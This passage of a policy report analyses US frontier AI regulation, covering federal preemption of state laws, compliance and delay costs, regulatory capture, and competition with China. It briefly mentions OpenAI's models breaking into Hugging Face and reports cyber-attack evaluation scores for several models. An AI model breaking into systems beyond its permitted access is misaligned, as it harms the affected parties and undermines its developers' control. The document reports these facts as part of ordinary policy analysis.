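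Even on the broadest reading, some of SB 53 would probably survive. It lets safety staff sue over retaliation, which the FRONTIER Act does not, and that right is not a disclosure by a developer, an audit or an incident report. California might also argue that it can still make companies follow their published frameworks, since that is different from making them publish the frameworks.

The clause is meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules, but it could also block the mildest of them while leaving room for one of the strictest. It would stop a state from asking a developer to publish its test results or requiring a permit before release. But it does not clearly stop a state from banning the release of a model that helps novices make pathogens, because a flat ban is not a disclosure, an audit or a report.

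State attorneys general could sue under the federal law. But in cases about independent verification, a state's lawsuit would stop if the US attorney general sued over the same violations. The state's case could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits, so a lenient federal settlement might end a tougher state case.

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had a draft in September that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Those talks stalled, and in November two House proposals instead set minimum federal standards that states could exceed. One was Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. The other was the SAFE AI Act outline, which Jacobs called "a floor – not a ceiling" in the release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

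| Proposal | Treatment of state law | Likely effect on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and pressure through federal grants | Stays in force unless a court strikes it down |
| White House framework, March 2026 | No state regulation of AI development | Most duties end |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Three-year ban on laws specifically regulating model development | Most duties unenforceable for three years, with similar federal duties |
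| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No "new substantive obligations" in three areas | Unclear; publishing and reporting duties may end |
| Trahan's revision and the SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Federal floor | Stays in force |

A federal floor would protect SB 53 but make a bill harder to pass, because preemption is the main thing that many companies and Republicans want from a federal law. Obernolte has long supported preemption, which may be one reason the November revision does not carry his name. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

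### What the courts have decided

The task force's most general argument is that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to make in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The ban applied equally to in-state and out-of-state producers, as SB 53 does to AI developers.

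Disclosure laws also face free-speech challenges. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, while xAI's lawsuit against it continued. The decision was preliminary but somewhat encouraging for SB 53, which also requires companies to publish information. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats the court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case for state power. That law deals with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, so even a clear ruling might not settle much about states' power to regulate catastrophic risk.

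In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't order states not to pass laws, and that preemption has to rest on a federal rule for private parties. A bare freeze on state AI laws would be easier to challenge on this ground than a preemption clause attached to real federal duties for developers.

### Where companies and state officials stand

OpenAI's blueprint proposes "reverse federalism", in which states would first pass similar laws and Congress would then write them into a federal law that replaced them. Khan describes the blueprint as codifying both recent and pending state laws. This approach would use the states' experience, but it would also fix the national standard at the level the states had reached. So far, that means transparency requirements and, in Illinois, an audit.

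Anthropic supports narrow preemption, and only alongside a strong federal law. Americans for Responsible Innovation takes a similar position but sets conditions that a bill must meet before it can preempt any state law on frontier AI. Agreeing on what counts as strong is difficult. Safety advocates thought Anthropic's leaked draft was too weak, so two groups could endorse the same principle and still disagree about whether a particular bill satisfies it.

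State officials of both parties have mostly opposed broad preemption. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the ten-year moratorium. In early 2026, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a transparency law for frontier developers, but the White House objected and the bill did not pass. Representative Maloy said the SAFE AI Act would leave room for Utah to write its own safeguards.

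### The gap between state and federal rules

A ceiling can leave developers with fewer duties temporarily, even if the federal law is eventually stronger. A critic quoted in Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* objected that the June draft would displace states in favour of federal testing and oversight frameworks "that do not yet exist". The July bill has the same problem because its preemption clause has no delayed start.

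Suppose the July bill became law on July 1, 2027, and courts read the clause broadly. California would have to stop enforcing its framework rules that day, but large developers would have until July 1, 2028 to publish a framework under the federal law. The federal government would have until December 28, 2027 to set up a channel for incident reports. Illinois's audits, due to start on January 1, 2028, would never begin, and developers would have another six months to hire an auditor under the federal rules. Most companies would probably leave their frameworks online in the meantime, but a company that broke its promises might face no penalty.

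Congress could prevent a gap in oversight by ending each state duty only when the matching federal duty is working. California would keep requiring incident reports until the federal office was accepting them, and Illinois would keep requiring audits until federal ones began. The trigger should be an event that outsiders can check, such as the first deadline for federal reports, provided the office can receive them by then. If the trigger were only a declaration by the Secretary of Commerce, an administration that disliked state laws could declare the federal system ready too early.

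The law should also let states finish cases over violations from before the switch, and restore state duties if a court blocks the federal rules or Congress stops funding the office. Companies would object that they might have to change systems twice, but they already have to comply with the state rules, and the inconvenience is small compared with a year in which nobody can enforce a safety framework.

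A federal floor avoids the gap because state duties stay in force. The duplicate paperwork would continue, but Congress could fix most of that by making states accept a copy of the federal report wherever the federal requirement is at least as strict as the state's.

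## How would oversight affect innovation and competition?

Duplicate paperwork is one of the smaller drawbacks of oversight. Rules can also delay a release, discourage a company from starting a project, protect established developers from challengers, or help foreign rivals catch up. These drawbacks differ enormously in size and come from different tools. An incident report takes staff time but delays nothing, whereas waiting for a licence may cost a company far more than applying for it. In return, oversight prevents harm, increases customers' trust, gives companies rules they can plan around, and reduces the pressure to cut corners when a rival is about to launch.

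### What compliance costs

There seems to be no good public estimate of what SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act would cost a developer, so the best evidence comes from similar rules.

The most relevant official American estimate is for a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed for frontier developers under Executive Order 14110. The department expected compliance to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculates that this is 333 hours per company and notes that three industry groups called the total far too low. If only five companies had to report, the same total would be 1,000 hours each.

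Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours compliance would take. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. This is a weak method, as the wide range suggests. The models also read the June 2025 bill, which was stricter than the final law because it required regular outside audits.

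The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of compliance costs. It assumes the strictest version of the EU rules then under negotiation, San Francisco salaries, five extra staff for each model, and a second outside evaluation after the model fails the first. Under these assumptions, compliance for a model trained with 10^26 operations would cost about €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent of an estimated €2 billion investment.

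| Rule | Estimated cost for one developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed federal reporting rule, 2024 | 333 hours a year, or about $170,000 | Industry groups said it was too low |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or about $0.5 million to $1.4 million | Language models produced the figures, and the bill later changed |
| EU Parliament's draft, 2023 | About €1.4 million per model | The final Act differs, and testing has become more demanding |

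The dollar figures assume $500 an hour, which is generous for most compliance work.

The EU estimate is probably too low for 2026. It includes about €410,000 for outside evaluation of the largest models, while testing one model with long agent runs could cost $1 million in computing power alone. But even ten times the estimate, €14 million, would not matter much to a leading developer. It is less than 0.2 percent of the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

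Independent verification under the FRONTIER Act would cost more. Anthropic plans to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, which suggests a rough upper figure of $200 million a year, or about half a percent of its compute spending at the autumn's rate. Little of that would be a cost of complying with a law, since Anthropic made the plan without being legally required to.

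Critics of the EU sometimes quote much larger figures. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that compliance costs up to 17 percent of an AI system's total cost, and up to €400,000 for some types. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the cost for a "high-risk" system at roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards. That category covers products such as software that screens job applicants, and the EU has separate rules for frontier models. Still, the figures show how much the size of the project matters, since €400,000 is 17 percent of the cost of a €2.4 million project but 0.02 percent of a €2 billion one.

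The Future Society's numbers show the same pattern. Compliance for a model trained with 10^24 operations cost a little over €800,000, or 1.34 percent of the investment. That was more than half the compliance cost for a model a hundred times larger. Because compliance costs are mostly fixed, they take up the largest share of spending at the smallest companies a law covers. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier starts at $1 billion of spending over 36 months, according to PolicyRisk's summary, or about $333 million a year. If the framework, audit and reports cost a company at that threshold $5 million a year, that would be 1.5 percent of its AI spending. This would be a real burden, but it is unlikely to put the company out of business.

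The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that auditing and data sharing in the June draft could put trade secrets at risk. A leaked training method could be worth more to a rival than all the compliance spending in the table. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this risk by letting a developer restrict auditors to its premises and forbid them to take notes.

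### What delay costs

The delay from a review can cost hundreds of times more than the paperwork. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in August 2026, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). If a new model would raise that by a tenth, each day of delay would postpone about $18 million in sales, and a 30-day review would postpone about $530 million.

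That figure overstates the company's loss, because customers keep paying for the old model and serving the new one costs money. If every developer has to wait for a comparable review, the delay also costs each company less than a voluntary one would, because customers have fewer alternatives. Users still have to wait for a better product.

Even without oversight, accidents would cause unexpected delays to some releases. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, and Kahn reported in August that some of the company's largest training runs were still on hold.

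Medicine provides the best evidence on regulatory delay. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA had to meet review deadlines. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues compared the value of earlier sales and treatment with the harm from drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn. They estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that the harm was at most 56,000 years, even if the faster process was to blame for every withdrawn drug.

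So the delay before 1992 had been very harmful, and much of it came from a shortage of reviewers. An AI agency with $20 million a year and compulsory testing could recreate that shortage. But faster reviews carried risks too. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. OpenAI's plan to let developers release a model when CAISI misses its deadline would put testers under similar pressure.

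Uncertainty about the rules can cause delay even when an agency has enough staff. Ariel Dora Stern studied high-risk medical devices in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). The first device of a new type took 7.2 months (34 percent) longer to win approval than later ones. Technical novelty explained little of the difference. Approval became faster once the FDA published objective guidelines for that type of device. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, probably because they had the least money to cover the wait.

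This result probably applies well to AI, because every frontier model is in some respect the first of its type. An agency that publishes its tests and pass marks in advance could review models faster without lowering its standards. The main difference is that a drug stays useful for decades, while a rival may overtake a frontier model within months. A fourteen-month review would outlast the commercial life of many models, so copying the drug approval procedure directly would make most releases not worthwhile.

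### Projects that never start

A company can also respond to a rule by staying small or not building something, and this effect is hard to measure because nobody can directly count products that were never built.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, links French company records to patents to measure one way regulation affects innovation. In France, many labour rules begin to apply when a company reaches 50 employees, and the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below that size. When demand in their export markets rose, firms just below the threshold also increased their patenting less than other firms did. Growing would have brought them under the rules, so they had less reason to invent things that would make them grow.

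The economists then added up these effects in a model of the whole economy. They estimated that the rules acted like a tax of about 2.5 percent on profit and reduced total innovation by about 5.4 percent. The loss was in minor improvements. Firms that did innovate were as likely as before to produce radical inventions, presumably because a breakthrough brings enough growth to outweigh the burden of the rules.

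*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, found a much larger effect from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The study tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the law took effect in May 2018, and the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users. The drop in new apps matters more, because developers can't predict which ideas will succeed, and some of the apps never launched would have become popular. The study compares periods before and after the law, so other changes in Google's store could account for part of the fall.

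Neither result transfers directly to frontier developers. The French threshold affected thousands of ordinary firms that could easily stop at 49 employees, and the GDPR applied to hobbyists whose apps earned almost nothing. A frontier developer with $490 million in revenue would not turn away customers to avoid a compliance bill of $1 million or $2 million. It might keep a training run just below 10^26 operations, since that is much easier than limiting its revenue, but its model would then be only slightly smaller.

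The studies do apply to the much larger group that builds on frontier models, which includes a few thousand small companies and university laboratories that adapt them for particular uses. Like the app developers, they try many inexpensive ideas, of which a few succeed. A rule that accidentally counted them as frontier developers could do the kind of damage that the GDPR study found. That is a strong reason to fix the FRONTIER Act's treatment of fine-tuned models, which may attribute the computation used in the original training run to whoever modifies the model.

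Licensing would also burden frontier developers more than current state laws do. If approval were slow or unpredictable, investors might decline to fund new developers. The French and GDPR estimates do not measure this effect, because neither set of rules required permission for each product.

### When safety rules help an industry

Early US aviation companies asked for regulation because they expected it to help their business. In the mid-1920s, anyone could build an aircraft and carry passengers in it, and crashes were common enough to frighten customers and insurers. At the industry's urging, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which told the Commerce Department to license pilots and certify aircraft. US airlines carried about 6,000 passengers that year and more than 170,000 in 1929. Most of that growth had other causes, including better aircraft, government airmail contracts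 and the excitement over Charles Lindbergh's flight to Paris in 1927, but the rules didn't prevent it.

Aviation agencies around the world normally accept the FAA's approval of an American aircraft with limited checks of their own. That trust failed after the second 737 MAX crash, when China's regulator and many others grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. Boeing's direct costs came to about $20 billion, far more than it would have spent on a second sensor and better pilot training. An American AI agency with a reputation for honest tests could earn similar trust and make it easier to sell American models to foreign banks, hospitals and governments.

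The comparison with aviation is weaker for misuse. An unsafe aircraft can kill its passengers, so they have a strong reason to avoid an airline with a bad record. Most victims of a pathogen engineered with an AI model would never have used the model, so customers gain little by choosing a developer with better safeguards against such misuse. The need for customers' trust therefore gives companies a stronger commercial reason to prevent unreliable behaviour than to prevent misuse.

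Amodei argues that there are other market incentives for safety. He says that Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. If this "race to the top" were strong enough, a law would add cost and little safety. It has had some effect, since several developers adopted safety frameworks before any law required one. But Amodei doesn't rely on it for the most important measures. He wrote in the same essay, about a 60 to 90-day wait and other limits, that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as quoted by VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

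Companies also benefit from knowing the rules in advance. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that when the Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that some AI executives who had backed President Trump's promise of deregulation called the crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Executives may exaggerate, but their complaint shows that a country without an AI statute can still have AI regulation, because officials will use whatever powers they have in an emergency.

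Predictable rules can also become rigid. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues that licensed verifiers would keep the regime flexible because Congress would not have to write technical standards into law. The device study suggests that this flexibility should have limits, because a developer needs to know, before designing a model, what its verifier will test.

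### A break-even calculation

A simple way to compare costs with benefits is to ask how much safety a rule would have to buy. Let *C* be the yearly cost of oversight for one developer, *L* the loss from a disaster that its models might cause, and Δ*p* the amount by which oversight reduces the yearly probability of that disaster. Oversight pays when

Δ*p* × *L* > *C*

All the inputs in this example are illustrative. Oversight costs $120 million a year: $20 million for staff, testing and audits, and $100 million for delayed releases. To break even, it has to reduce the probability of a $1 billion disaster by 12 percentage points, because $120 million is 12 percent of $1 billion. For a $100 billion disaster, a reduction of 0.12 percentage points is enough. The table adds a cheap reporting rule and the 30-day delay from the earlier example.

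| Yearly cost of oversight | Reduction needed for a $1 billion loss | For a $10 billion loss | For a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million (reporting only) | 0.2 points | 0.02 points | 0.002 points |
| $120 million | 12 points | 1.2 points | 0.12 points |
| $530 million (30-day delay) | 53 points | 5.3 points | 0.53 points |

If a $1 billion disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $50 million a year, so even perfect oversight could not justify a cost of $120 million. If a $100 billion disaster has a 1 percent yearly chance, oversight that prevents a tenth of such disasters avoids $100 million in expected losses, just short of its cost, while oversight that prevents a fifth avoids $200 million and easily justifies it. The answer therefore depends on how well the rules work, which has less evidence behind it than any other input.

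The reporting rule is much easier to justify, because it has to prevent only one $100 billion disaster in 50,000 years of operation to justify its cost. People who disagree strongly about the size of the risk can therefore still agree on incident reporting, though they will disagree about long waits before release.

The sum leaves out several things that would make oversight look worse. It includes the developer's delayed sales but not what users lose while they wait for a better model, such as a month's delay to a medical discovery. It also leaves out projects that never start. Finally, it assumes that the danger disappears when the regulated developer behaves safely, although an attacker might use an unregulated model instead.

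Other omissions make the calculation understate the benefits of rules. One set of rules may reduce several risks at once, but the calculation counts only one. It also treats a loss of $100 billion as a hundred times worse than a loss of $1 billion, though most people would pay extra to avoid the larger one, and it has no good way to value human extinction or a permanent loss of control. A disaster could also damage the AI industry. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, but it turned many Americans against nuclear power and led to much stricter rules. Orders for new plants were already falling because of high costs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not approve another new reactor until 2012.

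### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture can mean that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, or that companies shape the rules to keep out rivals. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser and now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accuses Anthropic of shaping rules in this way. In October 2025 he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that he found the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

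Sacks made the charge more specific in 2026. In August he said that an AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In December VandeHei and Allen quoted him objecting that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's latest plan but companies making many small custom models cannot.

Oversight can favor large companies because compliance costs are mostly fixed, and the GDPR seems to have helped at least one incumbent, Google. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg examined more than 27,000 websites and the technology suppliers they used for advertising, analytics and similar services. Just after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 percent. Websites mostly dropped smaller suppliers and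 kept Google. The number of suppliers they used returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018, so the initial effect was partly temporary.

According to Kahn, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors, with exemptions based on revenue, training cost or a model's ability. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act say much the same. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill covered only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models.

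This reply works well for the small custom models that Sacks mentions, because hardly any of them would come near 10^26 operations. The exceptions are those that modify a frontier model and fall into the drafting gap on fine-tuning. VandeHei and Allen write that safety advocates also worry about small downloadable models, because users can remove the safeguards. The exemptions that protect competition therefore leave some risk uncovered.

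The reply is less complete for a company trying to become one of the handful. Khan describes audits and testing before release as a "tollbooth" that a startup reaches when it enters the frontier tier, and says the effect depends on where the threshold is and who pays. The audit fee looks small beside the price of the computers. A challenger that has to spend $1 billion to build a competitive model will not give up over a $5 million audit. Delay could do more damage. A company with one model and 18 months of funding would lose a sixth of that time in a three-month queue, while an incumbent could rely on sales of its existing models. Publicly funded testing and a guaranteed place in the queue for new entrants would reduce this disadvantage at little cost.

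Some of Anthropic's proposals would serve its commercial interests more than others. The wait before using a new model to build the next one would probably slow the leading companies most, since the delay grows with the speed-up that the new model provides, so it is hard to explain as a plan to protect a leader. Strict rules on publishing weights are more suspicious, because Anthropic sells access to models it keeps private and competes with companies that give theirs away. Amodei says he wants to "leave room for open-weights models", but a demand that developers prove a model safe before publishing its weights would fall entirely on his competitors. There is a good safety case for that demand, but because it would also help Anthropic, officials outside the company should decide how strict it is.

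Safety advocates, by contrast, thought Anthropic's leaked draft bill required too little of Anthropic, and a weak federal law that replaced stronger state laws would also be a form of capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Laws can also be weakened before they take effect. In March 2026, amendments to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Matching California's law was a legitimate reason for the change, but the change also benefited the companies subject to the penalties.

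Capture of the regulator may be the greater long-term danger. Khan points out that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the most about the technology, usually a frontier developer. Public notice and comment let rivals and outside researchers object, but this process works poorly if only the developers can understand the proposal. That is one more reason to pay for independent specialists inside the agency.

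Motives don't help much in choosing between the two sides, because both have a financial interest. Sacks comes from venture capital, which profits from startups, and Anthropic profits from its position at the frontier. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* describes an interview in which Sacks said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that safety was up to developers. That position also leaves the largest companies in charge, without requiring them to show how they keep their systems safe.

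### Competition with China

Sacks also argues that an AI agency would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints". The strength of this argument depends on how large the American lead is and how much a given rule would shrink it.

The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the British and American testing institutes published a joint assessment of its cyber abilities a week later. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, one of the tests was apparently The Last Ones, the simulated attack AISI had used to test Mythos Preview.

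| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full takeovers in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 17 | 1 |
| Leading American models (July 2026) | 28.5 | 6 or 7 |

On this exercise, Kimi K3 ranked between two American models three and five months older. It was further behind at writing working exploits for flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. The best American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Two cyber tests can't establish the gap in other fields. American developers also have stronger unreleased models.

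If the lead over Chinese developers is about four months, disclosure, incident reporting and yearly audits would barely change it, because they do not make anyone wait. A 30-day review before each release would use up a quarter of the lead in the market, but the developer and the government could keep using the model during the review, so the country's best systems would not fall a month behind in capability. Requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one would slow development itself, and several such waits in a row could use up the whole lead if Chinese developers did not wait too. Competition with China is therefore a good reason to oppose long unilateral waits, but not most of the FRONTIER Act.

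Some oversight would protect America's lead over China. If Chinese spies copied the weights of the best American model, a four-month lead would be lost in a day. Security requirements and prompt reports of theft make that less likely. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without their own frontier developers to keep open-weight models as a hedge against losing access to American ones. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, and the sudden loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave foreign customers a reason to follow that advice. Kahn notes that the British government began to study how much a similar cut-off would hurt its economy.

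China also regulates AI. Besides its filing rules for public AI services, it has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, which Kahn points out is stricter than anything in US federal law. An amendment to its Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks. Sacks is still right that these are not the same constraints, because the filing rules include nothing like an independent check on whether a model could help make a pathogen.

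American rules also can't control a Chinese model that anyone may download. The joint assessment found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Such a model reduces Δ*p* in the break-even sum because some attackers would switch to it. The reduction is smaller for abilities that only the leading models have, so rules for those models mainly give defenders time to repair their systems before an open-weight model catches up.

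The American and Chinese governments both have some interest in preventing AI accidents that could spread across borders. In a note to his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not slow either country, but it also would not show whether the other side was keeping to a limit on development. An agreement on waiting periods would need a way to verify that. Until there is such an agreement, American officials have reason to keep any compulsory wait short compared with the American lead.
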